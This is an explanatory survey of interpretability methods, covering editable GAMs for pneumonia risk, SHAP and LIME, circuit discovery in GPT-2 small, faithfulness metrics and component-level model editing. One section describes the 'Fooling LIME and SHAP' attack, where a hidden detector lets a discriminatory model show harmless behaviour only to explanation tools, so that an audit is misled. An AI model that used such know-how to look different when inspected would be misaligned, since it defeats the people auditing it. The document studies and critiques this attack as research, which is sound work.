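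The GAM's simpler structure did not reduce its accuracy. On 14,199 patients with 46 variables each, it had an AUROC of 0.854, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees). Adding ten terms for pairs of variables raised the GAM's AUROC to 0.858. One of these terms combines age with cancer, because cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest patients. People can still read a pair term as a two-dimensional chart, but anyone removing a variable also has to check the pair terms that contain it.

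Setting the asthma term to zero is a cautious repair. Caruana and colleagues also suggest redrawing the term so that asthma raises the risk, but the data don't show by how much, because so few asthma patients went without intensive care. They warn against reading any of the curves as causal effects. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients get early care too. Editing the finished curve is safer than deleting the asthma column and retraining, because the new model might learn the same pattern through lung disease or wheezing.

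### What the doctors changed

In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) present GAM Changer, a browser tool that shows a GAM's curves and lets people drag, flatten or smooth them. After each edit, it recalculates the model's accuracy and lists the patient groups the edit affects. They used it on the pneumonia data with a physician from their team.

They set the asthma term to zero. The age curve had two problems. The predicted risk of death jumped by 4.89% between ages 86 and 87, which could keep slightly younger patients from getting a hospital bed, so the team drew a straight line from 81 to 87. Above age 100, the predicted risk fell to about that of someone 30 years younger. The drop might reflect the good genes of people who live that long, or how few of them were in the data. The physicians didn't want to deny care to very old people on that evidence, so the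 team raised the curve to match slightly younger patients. This edit affected 28 patients in the tool's sample, disproportionately women. It turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004.

Another physician edited a model, trained on data from 26,564 patients, that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. Its temperature curve had a small dip between 103 and 104 °F. The physician flattened the dip, suspecting that doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring these fevers down, which delayed treatment beyond the period the model covered. The physician also raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure readings, many of which are probably errors. This will produce more false alarms, but the physician preferred those to missing a child with sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that in prostate cancer screening, missing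 a case would be preferable to raising a false alarm.

None of this shows that the edited models are better for patients. The test data can't show it either, because the patients in it received the same care that caused the asthma pattern. A safer model may even score worse on that data. For this reason, Wang and colleagues planned to monitor the sepsis model in a large hospital.

The edits also depend on who makes them. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a loan model that rated applicants with almost no debt as less likely to repay than applicants with a little. Five thought this made sense, since people without debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, one because they thought a model shouldn't penalize people for having no debt. Another participant worried that anyone with access to the model could add whatever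 relationship they wanted.

### Shapley values for models without curves

A random forest or a neural network has no separate curve for asthma, because asthma's effect can depend on every other variable. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's earnings among its members, give a list of contributions for such models that looks much like a GAM's. For a model with n variables, the score of variable i is

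φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of variables other than i, |S| is the number of variables in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the variables in S are present. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the variables in which exactly those in S come before i.

Suppose a model has learned that asthma matters only for patients with a high fever, because only they went to intensive care. Each variable is 1 or 0, with a baseline of 0, and the risk score is

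f = 0.8 × old + 0.6 × fever − 0.9 × asthma × fever

An old patient with asthma and a fever has a score of 0.5. Adding asthma to each possible set of the other variables gives:

| Variables already present | Weight | Change from adding asthma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 |
| Old | 1/6 | 0 |
| Fever | 1/6 | −0.9 |
| Old and fever | 1/3 | −0.9 |

Asthma's Shapley value is therefore −0.15 − 0.30 = −0.45. The same calculation gives 0.8 for old age and 0.15 for fever, and the three values add up to 0.5.

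Someone who read this list as if it came from a GAM would make two mistakes. They would expect the patient's score to rise by 0.45 without asthma, when it would rise by 0.9. They would also think that fever raises this patient's score, when it lowers it by 0.3, from 0.8 to 0.5. Fever's Shapley value is positive because the average includes cases without asthma, where fever raises the score. In a GAM, a variable makes the same difference whichever others are present, so its Shapley value equals that difference, which is the height of its curve relative to the baseline.

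For 46 variables there are about 70 trillion sets, too many to run. SHAP, the method and software that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, has a general version that samples some of the sets and fits a linear model to the outputs. Its coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. The fit weights each set by

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, compare this with LIME, an older method that also fits a linear model around one prediction. LIME adds random noise to the patient's values and gives more weight to the altered patients that are closest to the original. SHAP's weights come from the Shapley formula, and LIME's are a rule of thumb.

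### Two meanings of absent

SHAP still needs a value for each variable it treats as absent. Interventional Shapley values fill these in from other patients, chosen without regard to the variables that are present. Conditional Shapley values fill them in only from patients who match on the present variables.

Suppose half of all patients have asthma and the same half wheeze. The model scores asthma at −0.4 and ignores wheezing, so the average score is −0.2. For a patient with both, the interventional values are −0.2 for asthma and 0 for wheezing, while the conditional values are −0.1 each. Everyone who wheezes has asthma, so learning only that the patient wheezes moves the expected score from −0.2 to −0.4.

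The interventional values are more useful to a developer who wants to edit the model, because they are zero for any variable the model doesn't use. The conditional values are more useful to someone about to retrain it, because they suggest that a new model could recover the asthma pattern from wheezing if the asthma column were removed.

Conditional values require an estimate of how all 46 variables vary together, which is hard to make. Interventional values require running the model on patients who don't exist, such as one with asthma who doesn't wheeze. The training data gives no information about what the model should predict for such patients.

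### Models built to mislead LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used those nonexistent cases to design an attack. They imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory model but has to let a regulator, who can't see the code, examine it with LIME or SHAP. The company combines three models. One makes the discriminatory decisions, another bases its decisions on an irrelevant variable, and a detector estimates whether an input is a real person or an artificial case generated by an explanation method. Real people get the discriminatory decisions, and artificial cases get the harmless ones.

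They trained the detector, a random forest of 100 trees, on real records and on the altered copies that LIME or SHAP would make. In a dataset of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the discriminatory model used only race. LIME and SHAP ranked race first when applied directly to that model. When applied to the combined model, they shifted the importance to the irrelevant variables, even though both models made the same decision about nearly every real defendant.

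Chauhan and colleagues repeated the experiment on the defendants' data with detectors of varying quality, measured by the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. LIME kept working until the F1 score passed about 0.75, then failed quickly. SHAP began to fail at around 0.5, but more gradually, and only a very accurate detector fooled it completely.

Chauhan and colleagues proposed multiplying each variable's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combination stayed reliable up to an F1 of about 0.75 and then declined more slowly than LIME. But the detectors in this test targeted LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that a fair test needs a detector built to target the combination. The combination might fail such a test, because a product is close to zero whenever either factor is, so an attacker who hides race from one method may also hide it from the combined score. Two negative scores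 also multiply to a positive one. The products no longer add up to the change in the model's output, so they are little help in deciding how large an edit to make.

Developers tuning their own models are unlikely to build a detector into them, but a similar problem can arise by accident. Interventional scores depend on how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs, and in a flexible model that behaviour is mostly a by-product of training. A GAM can't contain such a detector, because a detector has to respond to unusual combinations of variables and a sum of separate curves can't.

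### When a score can't tell up from down

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a limit on some attribution methods that holds even for models that weren't built to produce misleading explanations. It applies to methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

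Two models with a single variable x illustrate the reason. Both output 0 at the baseline of x = 0 and 2 for a patient with x = 2. The first is f = x. The second rises to 3 at x = 1 and then falls, following f = 4 − x. A complete method has to give x a score of 2 in both cases. Yet increasing x to 2.5 raises the first model's output to 2.5 and lowers the second's to 1.5, so nobody can tell from the score whether a higher x would raise the patient's risk.

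The theorem limits what a score can guarantee when little else is known about the model. It doesn't imply that SHAP misleads on every model, and there is much less room for error when the model is known to be nearly linear. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends answering the question directly, by first defining the task and then running the model repeatedly on suitably changed inputs. For the two models above, one extra run at x = 2.5 is enough to answer it.

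A GAM's score for a single patient has the same limitation. In the pneumonia model, patients in their early seventies and patients just over 100 get similar scores for age, although the curve is rising in the early seventies and has just dropped at 100. Wang and colleagues found the drop because they looked at the whole curve.

### How data scientists read the two kinds of report

An exact report is of little use if people misread it. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using GAM and SHAP charts to look for common problems in a dataset and a model, then surveyed 197 more. Participants tended to trust the tools too much and misuse them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

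Overtrust matters more with SHAP than with a GAM. A GAM's curve shows what the model computes, so someone who trusts it can be wrong only about what the curve means in the world. Trusting SHAP in the same way can lead to an edit that has twice the expected effect, as with asthma in the three-variable model.

### Building the model around the attribution

If attribution is unreliable because models aren't trained for it, developers can change the model instead of the attribution method. *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for graph neural networks, which work on connected data such as molecules, by allowing only operations that keep the output a polynomial in the inputs. Integrated gradients can then be computed exactly, because a polynomial's average gradient can be calculated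 from a few well-chosen points. For a model with L nonlinear blocks, 2^(L−1) points are enough.

For f = x² with a baseline of 0 and a value of 3, one point halfway between them is enough. The gradient there is 2 × 1.5 = 3, and multiplying it by the change in input, also 3, gives 9, the whole change in output. Three blocks need four points, far fewer than an ordinary network usually needs.

Feng and colleagues report competitive accuracy, and attributions more faithful than those from the methods they compared. Exact integration removes the numerical error, but the attributions still depend on the choice of baseline, and interactions between inputs are still a problem.

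*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from the company Guide Labs, starts from the two conditions for faithfulness described earlier, which are agreement with interventions and training on the altered states that interventions create. A GAM meets the first exactly but can fail the second where a curve has no data under it. In the pneumonia data, for example, no patient has a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, because the hospitals coded normal rates as 0, so the curve in that range is guesswork.

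Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, to meet both conditions. During training, the model repeatedly filled in text in which a random share of the words had been replaced by a mask. Masking a word to measure its contribution therefore gives the model a familiar kind of input, so the mask works as a baseline. SHAP has no such baseline for a model trained without missing values.

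To meet the agreement condition, the last step of Steerling-8B is a sum, much like a GAM. The logit of each possible next word is the total of the contributions of individual concepts plus a remainder:

logit = Σ (contribution of each concept) + remainder

The concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, which Guide Labs compiled from its training texts and used to label those texts. If a concept contributes 2 to a word's logit, removing the concept at this step lowers the logit by exactly 2. Developers can steer the model by turning a concept up or down, although the second condition holds only while they stay within the range of strengths seen in training. The extra machinery is 4% of the model's weights. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

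Steerling-8B is less transparent than the pneumonia model in two ways. First, a GAM's curves take facts such as a patient's age as inputs, whereas Steerling-8B's sum takes concept strengths computed by an ordinary opaque transformer. A developer can see that a concept raised a word's logit, but not why the transformer detected that concept. Second, a model could route most of its prediction through the remainder instead of the concepts, although training penalises this.

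The labels can also be incomplete. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The concept's score would correctly predict how removing it would change the output, but a developer who turned it down to affect only sports would also change how the model handles gender.

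## The circuit that picks a name in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Unlike Steerling-8B, it has no parts designed to be readable. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it usually continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained this behaviour with 26 of the 144 heads. These heads and the connections between them form a circuit, which is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one task. This is the most studied circuit in any language model, so researchers have tested its faithfulness in more ways than they have for most other circuits.

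The measured output is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

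### What the heads do

An attention head scores how well a query, computed at the current word, matches a key from each word up to that point. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head then moves information, called a value, from each word to the current position in proportion to that word's weight.

Wang and colleagues found that the model finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the other.

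| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
| Induction heads | Do the same job by attending to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the end of the text and turn the name movers away from "John" |
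| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | Replace the name movers if someone switches those off |

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a form of activation patching called path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They let the change reach the logits directly, but not through any other head. Patching any of three heads in layers 9 and 10, the name movers, greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching two others greatly increased it. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, found the four S-inhibition heads, and continued backwards.

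Wang and colleagues also checked the roles by testing whether heads copy the name they attend to. All three name movers did so more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position. *MIB* (2025) gives the formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to the logit difference, in which the position signal has a weight of 2.31 and the name signal 0.99. So the name movers mainly avoid the place where "John" first appeared, and to a lesser extent the word "John" itself.

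*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium. One difference is that the negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of every name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident, while the one in GPT-2 medium may lower the score of the repeated name specifically.

### Scoring 32,491 connections

With path patching, the researchers had to choose what to test next over many rounds. Later methods score every connection, or edge, automatically. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads and a block of neurons called an MLP. Every head has three inputs (query, key and value), and each input receives the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. If the text input and the final output are also counted as components, the model has 32,491 edges.

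Suppose we want to patch the edge from an S-inhibition head to the query of a name mover.

1. Run a corrupted prompt, in which "Sally" replaces the second "John", and save the S-inhibition head's output.
2. Run the original prompt. When the name mover computes its query, subtract the S-inhibition head's original output from the sum it reads and add the saved one. Every other component still reads the original output.
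3. Let the rest of the model run and measure the change in the logit difference.

Doing this for every edge takes 32,491 forward passes per pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP), the subject of *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaces step 3 with a first-order estimate. For an edge from component u to component v,

EAP score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂D/∂(input of v)

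where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the original and corrupted prompts and D is the logit difference. If a head sends (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, and the gradient at the receiving end is (0.5, 3), the score is −2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = −1. EAP therefore predicts that patching this edge would lower the logit difference by 1. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the edges.

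Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined EAP with integrated gradients:

EAP-IG score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂D/∂(input of v), measured at blend k

Blend k mixes the two prompts' word embeddings, k/m of the way from the corrupted prompt to the original. Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough. They then built circuits from the scored edges, aiming to keep 1% to 2% of the edges while preserving at least 85% of the model's performance.

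### Where the gradient misleads

A first-order score is least reliable where the output is saturated, as attention weights often are. Suppose a head splits its attention between two words, and its match score for the first is 8 points higher. The softmax gives the first word a weight of 0.9997. If patching the query changes the difference from 8 to −2, that weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the gradient at the starting point is only 0.000335, so the first-order estimate of the drop is 10 × 0.000335 ≈ 0.003, more than 250 times too small.

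Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that this made attribution patching miss many important queries and keys. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly after patching the query or key, and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues also describe a failure caused by cancellation. A head can affect the output both directly and through later components. If the direct effect is 3 and the indirect effect is −2.5, the true total is 0.5. An estimate that overstates the size of the indirect effect by 20% gives a total of 0, and the head seems not to matter. To avoid this, they repeat the backward pass, removing one layer's contribution to the gradient each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. A head whose effects cancel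 only because of one layer then gets a nonzero score.

The choice of output can also make EAP fail completely. KL divergence, a common measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, is zero between the unaltered model and itself. Because zero is its minimum, its gradient there is also zero, and EAP gives every edge a score of 0. EAP-IG avoids this because it takes gradients on blended prompts.

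EAP is still useful despite these errors. In a small model that completes Python documentation, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* found only a weak match between EAP scores and exact patching (R² = 0.27), and EAP overestimated effects by a factor of about two. But averaged over three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC, an earlier method that patches edges one at a time, at recovering the edges of circuits that people had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues found EAP-IG's circuits more faithful than EAP's on many tasks, although circuits from exact patching were sometimes better than both. They also warn that a circuit can share most of its components with a known circuit without being faithful.

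### Is the circuit enough, and is it everything?

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when every component outside circuit C is at its baseline, and let M be the whole model. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap

|F(M) − F(C)|

which should be small. For their circuit, F(C) is 3.10 and F(M) is 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance.

But a circuit can pass this test and still leave out parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues found this when they ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had not been doing this job now copied "Mary" to the output. They called the eight with the largest direct effects backup name movers. This self-repair explains why path patching and ablation can disagree about the same head. Path patching kept the other heads from reacting, so it showed large direct effects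 for the name movers, but most of the effect disappeared under ablation, which let the other heads react. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

The OR model from earlier, in which either of two parts is enough, shows what faithfulness misses. A circuit containing only x₁ outputs 1, just as the model does. If we remove x₁ from both, the circuit outputs 0 and the model still outputs 1. Wang and colleagues turn this into a test of completeness. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

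|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where C∖K is the circuit without those heads and M∖K is the model without them.

A simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it looked better on faithfulness alone. But it did badly on completeness, because removing a group of its heads hurt the circuit much more than removing the same heads hurt the model.

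The full circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or one whole group at a time. It failed when they searched step by step for the most damaging set, and the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets they found mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say what they had in common. GPT-2 small therefore has ways of picking the name that the circuit doesn't include.

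### The score depends on the test

The figure of 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated it with small changes:

- Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating edges gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the whole model did.
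- Replacing activations with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although for edges the difference was not statistically significant.
- Ablating at every word position, instead of leaving alone the positions that the circuit specifies, also lowered the scores.
- The circuit did better on sentences that name the repeated person first than on sentences that name the other person first.

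The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.3. Averaging first gives 3.3/4.1, or 80%. Dividing first gives the mean of 75% and 300%, or 188%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score on their data too. Some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, so the good average is partly due to large errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

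Some of these choices change what the circuit is supposed to explain. The sentences with three unrelated names also call for a name at the end, so averages over them preserve the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to select which name. If researchers replaced the activations with zeros, the circuit would also have to determine that a name belongs there. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit has no single correct score until someone specifies the ablation and the metric. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

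More recent work has the same difficulty. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applied Wang and colleagues' tests to heads that learn a task from examples in the prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer. When the labels were symbols, the intact model had a margin of 0.55. Keeping only those 79 heads lowered it by 0.28, while keeping a random set of about the same size from the same layers lowered it by 0.65, so the choice of heads mattered. But a larger set of 189 heads had a margin of 0.89, well above the intact model's. The omitted heads had, on balance, reduced the margin, so a circuit that leaves such heads out can describe the model poorly even when it scores higher.

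### Many circuits for one behaviour

If several circuits pass the same test, which one a researcher reports may depend only on how they searched. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, which gives about 45,500 explanations in all.

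The problem got worse in larger networks, with the median number of explanations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. These networks are tiny, and language models may differ, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should explain why.

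Nobody can count all the circuits in a real language model, but researchers can check whether the same method keeps finding the same one. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested this on three tasks, including the name task, with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model with about a billion weights. For each task, it drew 100 resampled datasets and searched for a circuit in each. It measured the overlap of two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. The average was 0.56, and two circuits of 100 edges with that overlap share about 72. Rewording the prompts gave a higher average of 0.80.

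Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With EAP, the variation was often larger than the average effect.

Changing the search settings had a bigger effect than changing the data. In one comparison, the instruction-tuned Llama model had to complete a year so that it came after an earlier one. One version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges and another found one of 10. Their overlap was 0.086, or three shared edges, yet their answers differed from the model's on 19% and 20% of prompts. On the name task, the circuits for this model had only 3 to 12 edges, and their answers differed from the model's at least 69% of the time. The differences between those circuits may reflect a failed search more than the existence of many equally good explanations of the model.

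Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting the average overlap over at least 100 resamples, and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their measure counts every edge equally, so a circuit whose core edges stay the same may still fall below this threshold if its other edges change.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparently significant brain activity. They had tested many places in the brain without correcting for results that would appear by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It collects reports that feature attribution, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and other methods produced plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

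It proposes a statistical version of the random-weights check for heat maps, which runs the whole method again on B randomised versions of the network. If T is the score of the explanation, such as its faithfulness, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks reaches T, p is 1/21, or 0.048. Some of the networks can be only partly random. Randomising one block of layers, for example, tests whether that block matters.

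*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to probes rather than circuits. Probes are small classifiers that read information from a model's activations. They could classify film reviews as positive or negative using any layer of the language model BERT, with accuracy far above chance. But the test could not distinguish the trained BERT from 100 randomised copies at any layer. An accurate probe may therefore be picking up information that was already in the words.

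A circuit could pass this test and still be only one of several that explain the behaviour. Suppose both parts of the OR model copy the same input. The circuits {x₁}, {x₂} and {x₁, x₂} are then all perfectly faithful, and {x₁} and {x₂} tie for the smallest. If x₁ is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1 but circuit {x₂} predicts 0. Forcing x₂ instead rules out {x₁} in the same way, so only {x₁, x₂} predicts the outcome of every such test. In a large model, however, researchers don't know in advance which parts to force.

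### Newer searches and stricter tests

The methods above start again for each behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a single search program on 12 variants of three tasks, including the name task in GPT-2 small. It starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG scores highest and removes up to 30 at a time, or all the remaining edges out of one component. Its reward rises as the circuit gets smaller, with a large penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. Khadka defines faithfulness as

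f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL is the divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's, and KL_cut is the divergence with every edge removed.

Khadka then applied the program to seven new tasks. For one task, choosing "he" or "she", it found a circuit of 628 edges with f = 0.997, and a little more training reduced that to 390 edges at 0.995. Removing the original circuit destroyed the behaviour, and a random circuit of the same size had almost no faithfulness. The circuit contained all seven components that earlier researchers had identified, but this is weaker evidence, because a circuit with hundreds of edges could include many of the model's 144 heads by chance. Searching separately for each task still gives smaller circuits with less computation.

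*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million weights, into simple pieces that can span several heads. The pieces are trained so that each input needs only a few of them and the others can be removed in any combination without changing the output. The usual faithfulness test removes everything outside the circuit at once. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combinations whose removal does the most damage, and train the pieces to reduce that damage. Their search resembles the step-by-step search test that the name circuit failed, except that it removes the supposedly unnecessary parts.

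### Acting on a circuit

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence that repeated "John" instead produced this error only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

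Bushnaq and colleagues edited their small model's weights by hand, rewriting the part that helps to predict emotions. They present this as a proof of concept.

Developers could also use a circuit in fine-tuning by training only the weights inside it and freezing the rest. To show that the circuit helped, they would have to compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning and with training an equal number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers. Without the second comparison, they couldn't tell whether a gain came from the circuit or just from training fewer weights.

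The name circuit also suggests how adjusting a model's components could fail. A developer who wanted GPT-2 small to stop completing these sentences with "Mary" might fine-tune the three name movers until they no longer copied names, but the eight backup heads could then copy "Mary" to the output.

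## Scoring every component of an image classifier in order to edit it

Testing components one at a time can miss backups, like the heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the name movers are removed. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduces COAR (component attribution via regression), which instead removes many components at once, at random, and fits scores that predict the results. Each component gets one score for each image. The sum of the scores of the components that remain after an ablation predicts the model's output, and this prediction can be checked by running the ablation.

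Shah and colleagues used COAR mainly on image classifiers. In most of these, each component was a convolutional filter, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image to detect a pattern.

### Fitting the scores

COAR works on one image at a time:

1. Choose a random 5% of the components and set their weights to zero.
2. Run the model on the image and record the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. The model is right when the margin is positive.
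3. Repeat this tens of thousands of times.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which components were present:

margin ≈ b + Σ wᵢ (summed over the components still present)

The coefficient wᵢ is component i's score, so ablating the component lowers the forecast by wᵢ.

Suppose a classifier has three components. A and B both detect a horse's head, and either one is enough to add 4 to the margin for "horse". C detects grass and lowers the margin by 2. With only three components, we can run every possible ablation.

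| Components ablated | Actual margin | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 5 |
| A and B | −2 | −1 |
| A and C | 4 | 3 |
| B and C | 4 | 3 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 1 |

With a balanced set of ablations like this one, a component's score is the average margin with it minus the average margin without it. For A, these averages are 3 and 1, so A scores 2. B also scores 2, C scores −2, and b is 1.

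Every forecast is off by 1, because a sum of separate scores can't represent "either A or B". But the forecast correctly falls by 4 when both A and B are ablated. Leave-one-out scores, which come from ablating each component alone, are 0 for A and B, so a forecast based on them would not change.

The scores also depend on how many components each ablation removes. If every ablation removes a random 5% of a large model's components, only about 5% of the ablations that remove A also remove B. A's score is then about 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, so COAR misses the pair almost as badly as leave-one-out does. Removing more components at once would reveal more backups, but ablating 15% of the filters already made the convolutional networks much less accurate.

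### Checking the forecasts

Shah and colleagues scored the 2,306 filters of a ResNet-18 using 50,000 ablations, the 22,720 filters of a ResNet-50 using 100,000, and the 82,944 components of a vision transformer, each a row of a weight matrix, using 200,000. Each ablation takes one forward pass per image, so scoring the ResNet-50 took more than four times as many passes as leave-one-out would have.

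They then ablated new random subsets and measured the correlation between the forecasts and the actual margins. For the ResNet-50, the correlation averaged 0.65 with COAR and 0.34 with leave-one-out, the best of four rivals. The other three were a first-order estimate and two adaptations of integrated gradients. COAR still did better than leave-one-out when fitted with a fifth of the ablations, which requires slightly fewer passes than leave-one-out. For the ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the ablations removed 15% of the filters instead of the 10% used in fitting.

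A correlation of 0.65 means the forecasts account for about 42% of the variation in the margin. The test also favours COAR, because it removes random groups of components of the same size as those COAR was fitted to, while leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one component. COAR also worked on language models, with average correlations of 0.85 for GPT-2 on short stories and 0.66 for Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions.

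### From scores to edits

The editing procedure, COAR-EDIT, needs a few target images, where the model should change, and a few reference images, where it should not. For each component, it compares the average score μ on the two sets:

τ = (μ_target − μ_reference) / √(σ²_target / n_target + σ²_reference / n_reference)

Here σ² is the variance of the scores and n is the number of images. The developer ablates the k components with the most negative τ to raise the margin on the target images, or the k with the most positive τ to lower it.

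For example, a filter might average −0.5 on 10 target images, with a variance of 0.4, and 0.1 on 50 reference images, with a variance of 0.5. Then τ = −0.6 / √(0.04 + 0.01) ≈ −2.7, so the filter is a good candidate for ablation. But a filter that averages 0 on the target images and 0.6 on the reference images, with the same variances, has the same τ, and ablating it would make the model worse on the reference images without improving it on the target ones. A developer therefore has to check the edited model on other images.

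Shah and colleagues tried five kinds of edit, none of which involved further training.

| Aim | Components ablated | Accuracy on the target | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one photograph | 3 filters | Wrong to right | Average margin unchanged |
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 filters | 66% to 20% | Other classes unaffected |
| Recognise waterbirds on land | 210 filters | 64% to 83% | Average accuracy no lower |
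| Recognise blond men as blond | 26 filters | 47% to 85% | Test accuracy down 5% |
| Ignore a planted blue square | 25 filters | 37% to 84% | At most 1% change without the square |
| Ignore misleading text, artificial | 300 weight rows | 51% to 89% | Images without text unaffected |
| Ignore misleading text, real | The same 300 rows | 54% to 86% | The same |

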